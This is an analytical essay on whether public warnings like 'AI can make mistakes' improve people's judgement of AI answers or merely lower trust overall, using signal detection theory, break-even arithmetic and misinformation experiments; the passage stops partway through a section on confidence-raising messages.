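# Can public information campaigns calibrate trust in AI, or only lower it?

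## Trust, reliance and what a public campaign can change

Chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong. Companies, governments and health services have responded with warnings. The most common is a single line, "AI can make mistakes", which *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes is shown to users by both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Other warnings come through posters, videos or school visits. They are all meant to produce calibrated trust, which roughly means that people act on AI advice when it is right and don't when it is wrong. A message sent to everybody may not achieve this, and might only make people a little more doubtful of all AI advice.

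*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) gives an example from two officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone who wants to set up a local charity asks Google what it will cost. The AI overview, a summary that Google places above its search results, gives £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company in the UK has cost £124 by post or £100 online. If the summary carried the warning "AI can make mistakes", a reader who believed it would still not know whether to budget £13.

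The notice doesn't help with that decision, because its wording would be the same if the summary had given £100. A signal can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with one kind than with the other, and a standing notice appears with every answer. Its likelihood ratio is therefore one, so seeing it beside the £13 figure gives the reader no reason to change the odds they had given that figure. The notice may lower the reader's opinion of AI in general, but that opinion then applies to right and wrong answers alike.

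*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which describes the British government's own chatbot, has a section headed "Double-check your answers". This is a standing notice like any other, but the chatbot also links each answer to the official pages behind it, so readers who open the links can check that particular answer.

Another problem with standing notices is that people may stop seeing them. By 2023, ChatGPT had a line of small print under each conversation warning that what it wrote about people, places or facts might be wrong. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) quoted that line and expected many users to dismiss it as boilerplate. Derrick Feldmann, who works for the research arm of the Ad Council, an American public-service advertising body, writes on its *Learn With Us* page that the most widely published sentence in technology "may also be the most ignored".

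### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and control rooms, especially John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour; with a chatbot, it means acting on its advice.

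Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Information and experience shape a person's beliefs about the machine, those beliefs shape an attitude, in this case trust, and the attitude inclines the person towards an intention. The intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. A student working late may think poorly of a chatbot and still paste in its paragraph. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, and a campaign that lowers trust on a questionnaire may not change behaviour.

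Lee and See describe appropriate trust using two ideas that are easily confused. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

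An invented example shows the difference between calibration and resolution. A chatbot gets 95% of grammar questions right but only 55% of questions about official fees, so it is right 75% of the time over an even mix. One user gives every answer a 75% chance of being right. Another gives grammar answers 95% and fee answers 55%. Both users are calibrated, because the answers they rate at a given percentage are right that often. Only the second user's judgements have any resolution, which statisticians measure as the average squared gap between the success rate in each group of judgements and the overall rate. It is zero for the first user and 0.2 squared, or 0.04, for the second.

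*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the extreme case. People look at pictures of blood cells, half of them a type called blasts, and estimate the probability that each one is a blast. A person who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, meaning their answers carry no information beyond the overall frequency.

If a campaign persuades the user who says 75% to say 60%, calibration gets worse and resolution stays at zero. If the same user had started at 90% and come down to 75%, calibration would have improved, but resolution would still be zero. A uniform reduction in trust can therefore correct an average, but it cannot help anyone see that answers about grammar and answers about fees differ in reliability. Calibrated trust in the full sense must match a source's overall reliability and vary with its reliability on different kinds of question.

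Lee and See say that trust has high functional specificity when it follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the whole system, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time and between situations. Temporal specificity is hard for a warning in fixed words to support, because AI systems improve. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* predicted that warnings would persist long after errors had shrunk to fractions of a percent, and that the remaining mistakes would surprise people more. According to the Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has said that the advice to double-check will stay until ChatGPT is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". Because ChatGPT would have to meet that standard even in its weakest domain, there may be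 many subjects in which double-checking mostly wastes time long before the advice is dropped.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as the charity founder who budgets £13 does, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether a passport with four months left on it is enough to enter a certain country. The traveller is correctly told no, but remembers hearing that AI makes things up, ignores the answer and misses the flight.

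Overreliance and underreliance are both things people do, whatever they think or feel about AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point with the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot despite having the expertise to act differently. The older literature on automation calls the same pair misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

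A single act of overreliance does not prove overtrust. Someone who cannot check the answers and relies on a source that is right 95 times in 100 will accept five wrong answers, but may still have trusted the source exactly as much as it deserved. Both terms also presuppose that somebody knows the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also ask chatbots about life choices and ethical questions, where there is no clear benchmark and overreliance is much harder to detect.

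### What a campaign might change

In a public information campaign, an organisation sends the same short message to a large population, through advertising, media, schools or official notices, to change what people know or do. Luxembourg's Ministry of Education, Children and Youth ran *AI ≠ Human* (2026) from April to June, for people aged 12 to 30 and those around them. It used a website, social media, influencers, public advertising and visits to secondary schools by a robotic doll called René. Its slogans, among them "AI can't hug you back" and "AI remembers everything", are more about loneliness and privacy than about accuracy. Denmark's public health portal, Sundhed.dk, came closer to the charity founder's problem in November. Hansen reports in *Ny kampagne* (2026) that the portal warned Danes against trusting AI blindly on illness, and gave three reasons. The programs word their answers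 convincingly even when something is wrong or missing, they do not know the patient's medical history, and they can combine correct information wrongly or mix it with errors and outdated knowledge.

A public campaign can change only people's general level of trust in AI, their knowledge of which tasks and systems are reliable, and their skill and habit of checking answers. It cannot tell someone that a particular answer is wrong, because everyone gets the same message.

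The general level of trust is the easiest of these to target, and a plain warning targets little else. Lowering it helps people who trust AI too much on average but harms people who already trust it too little, and a campaign sends both groups the same message.

Knowing which tasks AI does reliably is more useful and harder to convey. The Danish point about medical history is one example, because it gives a patient reason to treat "what does this word on my test report mean?" differently from "should I worry about this pain?". Another is OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which lists where errors tend to occur (dates, quotations, citations, ambiguous questions) and advises users that confidence is not a sign of reliability. But someone must have this knowledge before a campaign can spread it, and *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that lawyers don't have enough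 of it. American lawyers must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their AI tools, which Williams equates with Lee and See's calibration, and must check output in proportion to the task, which corresponds to functional specificity. Yet there is no adequate evidence of how often the tools fail at legal work, how badly, or how easily the failures can be detected. A public campaign would face the same gap on many more subjects, and whatever it taught would go out of date.

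Checking concerns a particular answer. It requires the skill to test a claim, for instance by opening the official page on fees, and the habit of doing so unprompted. People can be well aware that AI makes mistakes and have neither, which is why Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked the American public about awareness and checking separately. Some guidance already addresses checking. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026) aims to build practical habits, and one of the questions it covers is "Should I believe this?" Checking has limits, however. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented court case, which a search can expose, from errors of omission, such as a relevant case that the tool missed. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so the only way to find one is to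 do the work again. Checking also takes time, and a person who verified everything would gain little from asking. The habit therefore has to be selective, and choosing well what to check takes some knowledge of where the system fails.

A person can match their trust in AI to its reliability only by knowing which kinds of question it answers reliably or by checking its answers. They can often use that knowledge before an answer appears, whereas checking tests the particular answer.

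### Two expectations

Many people have expected warnings to sharpen judgement. In April 2023, when chatbots were new to most of the public, Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argued that helping people understand the problem mattered more than finding the precise term for it. Two former advisers to the leadership of the US Federal Trade Commission have since called, in Tech Policy Press' *Why We Need a Truth Campaign for the AI Era*, for "a massive, proactive public education campaign" alongside law enforcement. The reasoning is sensible enough, since fluent, confident prose looks competent, and someone who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a source has no reason to look one up. Many people probably know how to check but do not think to, so a reminder might be all they need. Lee and See's chain allows for this, since information shapes beliefs and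 beliefs underlie trust. They suggested that people might trust a machine more appropriately if they knew what it was for, how it worked and how well it had performed.

The opposite expectation is blanket scepticism: people accept less of everything and get no better at telling right from wrong. (In psychologists' terms, their response threshold rises while their discrimination stays the same.) This follows almost directly from the likelihood ratio of one. A general warning doesn't help people pick out the bad answers, and doubting all of them takes less effort than examining any. Zhou and colleagues observe that patients often lack the medical knowledge to verify what a chatbot tells them, and that lower trust may lead to avoidance instead of better decisions. They also draw on an older distinction in risk communication between making people aware of a threat and equipping them to respond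 to it. "AI can make mistakes" only makes people aware. Even Lee and See, who favoured giving people more information, cautioned that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust".

A message could both teach people something and lower their trust in AI generally. It could also have one effect on students and the other on older people.

### Why several kinds of evidence are necessary

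There have been too few trials of mass campaigns about AI to decide between these expectations, so the evidence has to come from related fields, each of which covers part of the question.

Survey experiments on misinformation randomly assign people to see a warning or not, then ask them to judge items that the researchers know to be true or false. When the set includes both kinds of item, these experiments can in principle distinguish better judgement from general doubt. But participants are shown the warning directly and judge the items soon afterwards, and neither is typical of everyday life. Field trials of real campaigns can show whether a message reaches people who did not ask for it and whether any effect lasts, though they seldom observe individual decisions about single claims.

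Health warnings have the longest history, and can show how whole populations behave over years. A tobacco warning cannot do harm by putting too many people off smoking. Warnings about medicines are closer to the case of AI, because medicines help many of the people who take them and a warning can deter some who would benefit. Trials that give people numbers, or tell them how uncertain a claim is, can show whether people take in a more exact message than "be careful".

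Experiments on AI advice come closest to the definitions above. Researchers control when the advice is right, so they can count what matters, which Williams describes as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical design, in which the experimenter varies how trustworthy a system is and measures how much people rely on it. It warns that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. These experiments tend to use tasks with a known answer and an error rate that the experimenter chose, which may be far from the rate people encounter at home.

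Surveys of trust cannot show calibration on their own. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, and a questionnaire about AI in general measures only trust. Comparing survey results with measurements of how often AI systems are right indicates whether the public trusts AI too much or too little, and for which kinds of question, and so whether lowering trust would move people in the right direction.

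## The arithmetic of lowering trust and of improving judgement

A warning may lead people to accept a smaller share of both right and wrong AI answers. To find out whether it has also improved their judgement, psychologists use signal detection theory, which grew out of 1950s work on signals sent through noisy channels.

### Discrimination and the response threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night. They hear what might be footsteps, see a vague outline, and have to decide whether a person is coming. The theory combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence, which varies from one occasion to the next but is higher on average when somebody is there. The observer picks a level and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

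A reader of AI advice has to detect whether an answer is right. The evidence is whatever makes the answer convincing to them, such as how well it fits what they already know. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. Right and wrong answers therefore form two overlapping bell curves on a scale from unconvincing to convincing. The response threshold is the point on that scale above which the reader accepts an answer.

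Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. The theory converts each share into a z-score. For a share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has p of the area to its left, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

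d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the point where the reader starts accepting answers. A negative c means the reader accepts answers readily, and a positive c means they are hard to convince. Both formulas assume that the curves are normal and equally wide, which is only roughly true of real judgements.

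*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to people deciding whether to follow an AI system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which designs tests of how well people work with AI, instead treats the error as the signal, so a hit is a mistake caught. This reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

The two measures can move separately. People may accept false information because they cannot tell it from true information or because they accept most things, and Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that these two faults need different remedies. They describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans were quite good at judging whether political claims were true. When asked which claims they would share, the participants chose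 true and false ones about equally often, even though their threshold was much higher for sharing than for believing.

### An invented campaign

Suppose people accept 90% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones before a campaign. After months of posters warning that AI makes mistakes, they accept 80% and 45%. Overreliance has fallen by 15 percentage points, which the organisers would probably call a success, but underreliance has risen by 10 points.

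Before the campaign, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c about −0.77. Afterwards the z-scores are 0.84 and −0.13, so d′ is about 0.97 and c about −0.36. People are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and perhaps slightly worse. Almost all of the change is that they need more convincing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

The difference is easier to see on a graph with F along the bottom and H up the side. As a person with a fixed ability to discriminate relaxes their threshold, they move along a curve from near the bottom left corner, where they accept almost nothing, to near the top right, where they accept almost everything. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For someone who is guessing, it is a straight diagonal. The better a person discriminates, the further it bows towards the top left corner, where they would accept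 every right answer and no wrong ones.

On the pre-campaign curve, people cautious enough to accept only 45% of wrong answers would still accept about 82% of right ones. After the campaign, people accepted 45% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, which is just below that curve. They had become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises discrimination over all thresholds, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Landy proves that it also equals the chance that a person shown one right and one wrong answer, and told to choose, will pick the right one. In the invented campaign, the AUC falls from about 0.77 to 0.75.

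### Why a discernment score can mislead

Many studies of misinformation report a score called discernment instead of d′ or AUC. Participants rate how true or reliable headlines seem, and the researchers subtract the mean rating of the false headlines from the mean rating of the true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that this score can change when only the threshold has changed.

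Their everyday example is marking essays. Higham moved from Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch there to bring the average down to about 62%. He thought no worse of any essay than before, but gave a lower mark for the same quality.

They then show the effect in a model. Six thresholds divide ratings from 1 to 7, and the curves for true and false headlines are always one standard deviation apart, so discrimination never changes. With thresholds at even intervals around the middle, true headlines average 4.50 and false ones 3.50, a difference of 1.00. When all the thresholds become stricter, the averages drop to 2.75 and 1.56, and the difference grows to 1.18. Belief in both has fallen, slightly more for false headlines, and a researcher would conclude that discernment had improved. If the thresholds instead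 stay centred but bunch together, so that people mostly answer 1 or 7, the difference rises to 2.18.

These changes barely affect the AUC, because it uses only the order of the ratings. In the evenly spaced case, 2.3% of true headlines and 0.1% of false ones are rated 7, 15.9% and 2.3% are rated at least 6, and 50% and 15.9% are rated at least 5. Each pair of percentages is a point on the ROC curve, and renumbering the scale would not move any of these points. Across the three versions of the model, the AUC varied by 0.019 and the difference score by 1.18. Higham and colleagues also found a prebunking experiment in which the difference score rose but the AUC did not.

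The invented campaign has the same defect. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted rose from 30 points to 35, so the posters improved discernment on the simple difference score, although d′ fell.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommended the difference score because many studies had measured only belief in false items, and on that measure an intervention that makes people doubt everything counts as a success. They also told researchers to look at true and false items separately, because two interventions can have the same difference score when one raises belief in all news and the other lowers it.

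The difference score can show whether people make better decisions, but not whether their judgement has improved. If half the answers on a test are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the share of correct decisions is 50% plus half the gap between H and F. For the invented campaign, that share rises from 65% to 67.5%, so people make better decisions on that test after the posters. They would do so at home only if about half the answers they get there are wrong. Guay and colleagues say that researchers should state the assumption that both mistakes are equally bad, and may need to give true items more weight because people see far more of them.

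### The break-even reliability

Let a be the share of AI answers that are right. The campaign prevents some wrong acceptances, which can happen only with the 1 − a of answers that are wrong, and causes some wrong rejections, which can happen only with the a that are right. It does more good than harm only if

(1 − a) × fall in overreliance × cost of accepting a wrong answer

is greater than

a × rise in underreliance × cost of rejecting a right answer.

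If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the invented campaign breaks even when 15 × (1 − a) = 10 × a, at a = 60%. The table counts wrong decisions per 100 answers, which are the wrong answers people accept plus the right ones they reject. It also includes an AI literacy lesson, likewise invented, after which people accept 94% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. The lesson raises d′ to about 1.53 and leaves c at about −0.79.

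| Answers that are right | Before | After the warning | After the lesson | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 | 24 | 40 |
| 90% | 15 | 22.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 98% | 11 | 20.5 | 6.9 | 2 |

The warning leads to 2.5 fewer wrong decisions per 100 answers when the AI is right half the time, but 7.5 more when it is right 90% of the time and 9.5 more at 98%. The lesson helps at any reliability because it reduces both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. At 50% reliability, most of the gain comes from catching errors, whereas at 98% nearly all of it (3.9 decisions out of 4.1) comes from accepting right answers that people used to reject.

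At 90% and 98%, people who accepted everything would do better than people who used their judgement, even after the lesson, because they would make only the AI's mistakes, while the others would add some of their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people given a confident AI prediction were less accurate than if they had followed it.

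The two errors often don't do equal harm, though. Somebody who rejects a right answer about a drug dose may lose ten minutes and have to phone a pharmacist, while somebody who accepts a wrong one may end up in hospital. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reliability at which the same warning breaks even rises from 60% to about 94%. The warning then does more good than harm when the AI is 90% reliable, but still does more harm than good when it is 98% reliable.

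The effect of rejecting an AI answer also depends on what people do next. Those who then open an official page will usually end up with the right answer, but those who guess may gain nothing, even if the AI was wrong. In Berger and colleagues' model, people who reject advice fall back on their own judgement, so being more willing to accept it helps when the AI is more accurate than they are and hurts when it is less accurate. In one of their datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Those people could have gained by taking more advice, without getting any better at judging it.

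Break-even reliability applies separately to each kind of question. The invented chatbot described earlier gets 95% of grammar questions right but 55% of questions about official fees. If both kinds of error count equally, the warning leads to 1.25 fewer wrong decisions per 100 questions about fees but 8.75 more per 100 about grammar. Over an even mix of the two, it leads to 3.75 more per 100. A poster that mentioned only fees could keep the gain and avoid most of the loss.

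### The same argument about news

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made a closely related argument about journalism in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), before chatbots were common. In their simulation, 1,000 people see news items, 5% of which are misinformation. They accept about 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the misinformation, rates taken from experiments. The "global information score" is the number of reliable items they accept minus the number of misinformation items they accept, as a percentage of all the news they see.

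The score starts at 57 − 1.5, or 55.5. Eliminating belief in misinformation would add 1.5, while each extra percentage point of belief in reliable news adds 0.95. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% does as much good as cutting acceptance of misinformation from 30% to zero. On these figures, the rise would have to be about 1.6 points, which is still very small beside a fall of 30. Their conclusion also held in versions of the model in which believing misinformation made people distrust reliable news.

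The global information score is the break-even formula applied to news instead of AI answers, with both kinds of error weighted equally. The invented warning would lower the score by 8.75 points for news that is 95% reliable. Acerbi and colleagues therefore advise anyone who teaches people to distrust misinformation to check that they haven't also taught them to distrust reliable news.

Two of the assumptions are open to dispute, the first being the 5%. It comes mostly from studies that measure how much of people's news comes from outlets classified as unreliable, and it leaves out group chats, memes and individuals' own posts. Acerbi and colleagues say the share may be higher outside Europe and the United States. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reply that on a reasonably inclusive definition misinformation is common enough to matter, and that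 it does affect what people believe.

The other assumption, that a false item does as much harm as a true item does good, matters more for AI. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, imagine a source whose content is 90% true and 10% falsehoods about a minority group. A campaign that raised trust in this source would improve the average accuracy of what people believe, but might also lead to violence.

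Acerbi and colleagues admit that their model leaves out misinformation that does extraordinary damage, but argue that every such piece has a true counterpart, and that believing the truth does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. But the formula depends on the average value of all true items, and most true items that people read, such as football results and weather forecasts, are worth little. The average falsehood could therefore still matter far more than the average truth, even if the true statement that corrects a dangerous rumour is very valuable. For the invented warning to do more good than harm where 95% of items are true, the average falsehood would have to matter about 13 times as much as the average truth. Acerbi and colleagues also cite evidence that even alarming misinformation tends to have little effect, which is the part of their case that Ecker and colleagues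 contest. The two sides disagree about how much harm a typical false belief does, not about the arithmetic.

### Choosing a threshold, and when to check

Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for an individual. Suppose someone finds an answer convincing to a certain degree. The likelihood ratio says how much more often right answers are that convincing than wrong ones. Multiplying it by a/(1 − a), the odds that an answer from this source is right, gives the odds that this particular answer is right. Accepting is the better choice when those odds exceed the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. So a person should accept when the likelihood ratio is above

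[(1 − a)/a] × (cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one).

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, this threshold is 1 at 50% reliability, so a person should accept any answer that looks more typical of right answers than of wrong ones. At 90% reliability it is 0.11, so a person should reject an answer only when it looks at least nine times more typical of wrong answers than of right ones. At 98% it is 0.02. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 1.1 at 90% reliability and 0.2 at 98%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, people's threshold before the invented campaign would be ideal for a source that is right about 69% of the time, and their threshold afterwards would be ideal for one that is right 59% of the time.

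Peh and colleagues describe overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. But the stakes alone cannot determine the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) say that scientists likewise cannot decide how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim without knowing the base rate. Landy gives the example of airport security. Missing a bomb would be catastrophic, which is a reason to stop a bag on the slightest suspicion, but almost no bags contain one, which is a reason to require stronger grounds.

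According to Landy, when experimenters change how common the signal is or how heavily mistakes are penalised, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. People who learned that an AI system was now right 98% of the time might therefore still reject too many of its answers.

Accepting and rejecting are not the only choices, because a person can also check. Suppose that a wrong answer would cost them a certain loss if they acted on it. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − a) × loss. A check removes part of this, in proportion to its chance of catching the error. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

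cost of checking < (1 − a) × chance of catching the error × loss.

If a wrong answer would lose someone £100 and a check catches 70% of errors, the check is worth up to £14 when the system is 80% reliable and only £1.40 when it is 98% reliable. That person might reasonably spend a quarter of an hour checking an answer from the less reliable system, and perhaps a minute or two on one from the better system. With £10,000 at stake, a check is worth up to £140 even at 98% reliability. This calculation assumes that checking never makes things worse. If a careless check sometimes persuades people to drop a right answer, the expected loss from that must be subtracted from the value of the check, and that loss grows as right answers become more common.

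People who do not check may therefore be behaving sensibly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an answer unverified when a task is too demanding. They also report that reliance depends on how accurate people think the AI is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what is at stake. The checking rule includes the AI's accuracy and the stakes directly, and the person's own accuracy as the chance of catching the error. A campaign could help people estimate all three better, but advising them to "always check" would not.

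A warning's break-even point also gives a rough estimate of how long the warning will stay useful. Suppose an AI system gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its error rate halves every year. If a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the invented warning starts to do more harm than good when errors fall to about 6 in 100, which takes about 20 months. If a wrong acceptance does twenty times as much harm, the warning stays useful for roughly another year. These dates assume that the campaign's effects stay the same while the system improves, and they may not. Even so, an organisation that prints "don't trust AI" on a poster should decide in advance what error rate would make it take the poster down. "Check before you act on anything expensive" would stay useful for longer, because the stakes for each reader don't shrink as the system improves, although the amount of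 checking worth doing does.

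## Survey experiments on warnings, fact-checks and media-literacy tips

Whether a general warning helps people depends partly on whether they already believe too much or doubt too much. The best evidence is about news, because researchers have asked very large numbers of people to rate the accuracy of headlines.

### How people judge news before any message

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In nearly all of the experiments, each participant rated both true and false headlines. True news got the higher average rating in 298 of the 303 comparisons. The average gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology.

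Pfänder and Altay also compared the mistakes people made on true and false news. On a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true, a perfect judge would rate every true headline 1 and every false one 0. Before weighting for sample size, true headlines averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, so the average rating was 0.40 away from perfect for true news and 0.36 away for false news. After weighting, the error on true news was larger by 0.32 standard deviations, so people in these experiments leaned slightly towards doubt. The results were similar when they used d′ and c on the studies for which they had raw data.

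Of the 42,074 people with individual ratings, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief. A warning sent to all of them would push the larger group further into excessive doubt. People were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones whichever party the headlines favoured, but they were much more doubtful of headlines that favoured the other side.

However, the lean towards doubt depends on which false news the researchers chose. Most took it from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. In three of the papers, with 10,170 American participants, researchers instead collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they came out, and participants and fact-checkers rated them soon afterwards. In those experiments, people were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards belief.

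False news is often more surprising or sensational than true news, which can help readers spot it. But a chatbot's wrong figure for a registration fee looks just like the right one, so people who doubt news too much may still believe AI answers too readily.

### Six kinds of message in three countries

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested whether common messages against misinformation also make people doubt true information. Between August and October 2022, they ran the same experiment with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. They randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of six messages, each shown as two posts on a mock Facebook page. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale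 and said how much they trusted seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government.

Three of the messages imitated existing practice, and each had an alternative that the researchers hoped would do less damage. The ordinary fact-check focused on the politician or outlet behind a false claim, while the alternative focused on the claim itself. The ordinary tips explained how to spot fake news, while the alternative explained how to tell biased reporting from balanced reporting. The ordinary news report described the threat of misinformation, and the alternative added that misinformation is not widespread.

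The table shows effects relative to the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| Message | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt of true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, focus on the source | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, focus on the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
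| Tips for spotting false news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
| News report without context | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |
| News report with context | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |

Hoes and colleagues write in their summary that all the interventions reduced belief in false information and also hurt the credibility of factual information, but their detailed results are less consistent. In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, and the tips for spotting bias did not reduce it in either country. Those tips were supposed to avoid raising doubt about true claims, but they raised it in both countries. The alternative versions almost never did better than the ordinary ones. The Polish figures also need some caution because the reported standard deviations are larger than a four-point scale allows at the reported averages.

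Some of the messages lowered belief in true and false claims alike and did little to help people tell them apart. In the United States, the news report without context lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and of true claims by almost as much. If a one-point drop in belief counts equally for both, the break-even formula implies that such a report does more good than harm only where fewer than about 53% of claims are true. For the fact-check that focused on the source, the figure is about 77%. The share of true claims in most people's news is probably higher than both figures.

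Hoes and colleagues also calculated the difference between ratings of true and false claims. In the United States, only the two fact-checks increased it. In Poland, none of the messages did, and the news report without context reduced it. As explained earlier, this difference can rise when only the threshold has changed, so even the American fact-checks may not have improved discrimination. The fall in Poland is bad whether it came from a changed threshold or from worse discrimination, because people who saw the news report ended up with less accurate beliefs overall than people who saw nothing.

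In Hong Kong none of the messages had a significant effect, although the estimates were mostly in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the younger Hong Kong sample may already have known more about misinformation. Only 9% of it was 55 or older, compared with about a third of the American and Polish samples.

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, every effect had disappeared. This suggests that a single post does little lasting harm or good.

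Trust in institutions hardly changed in any country. People became more doubtful of particular claims but reported about as much trust in journalists and scientists as the control group did. An organisation that judges a campaign by asking people how much they trust a source might therefore miss changes in what they believe.

About 35% of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the message. Excluding them did not change the results, but the failure rate is high for paid participants who had been told to read carefully.

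### Tips for spotting false news

The tips in that experiment had weak effects, but earlier work was more encouraging. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) ran experiments around elections in the United States and India, using tips modelled closely on a campaign that had reached people in 14 countries. Few misinformation experiments have used material so close to that of a real mass campaign.

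The tips lowered the perceived accuracy of both mainstream and false headlines, but they lowered it more for false ones. The gap between the two ratings grew by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India.

As with the American fact-checks, the wider gap isn't enough to tell whether people became better judges. That would require calculating the area under the ROC curve from the individual ratings.

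Media-literacy tips can also do harm by making people doubt valuable, true information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) describes an experiment in which tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. Someone who learns to distrust cancer news may ignore a story about a screening test they need.

Tips have the advantage of taking only a minute to read, whereas a media-literacy course takes weeks and reaches far fewer people. The researchers who studied cancer news also point to evidence that the benefits of tips on political news last for several weeks, which they take as a sign that people learned something and were not merely on their guard. In Hoes and colleagues' follow-up, however, the effects disappeared within a week, which suggests otherwise. The two sets of tips may have differed in important ways, and a post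 that someone glances at on a mock Facebook page is weaker exposure than a full page of advice.

### Messages that raise confidence

The messages discussed so far all tell people to be careful. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, instead tried to restore confidence that people had lost without good reason. Their study covered the United States and Brazil, where Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had each claimed that fraud affected elections they lost.

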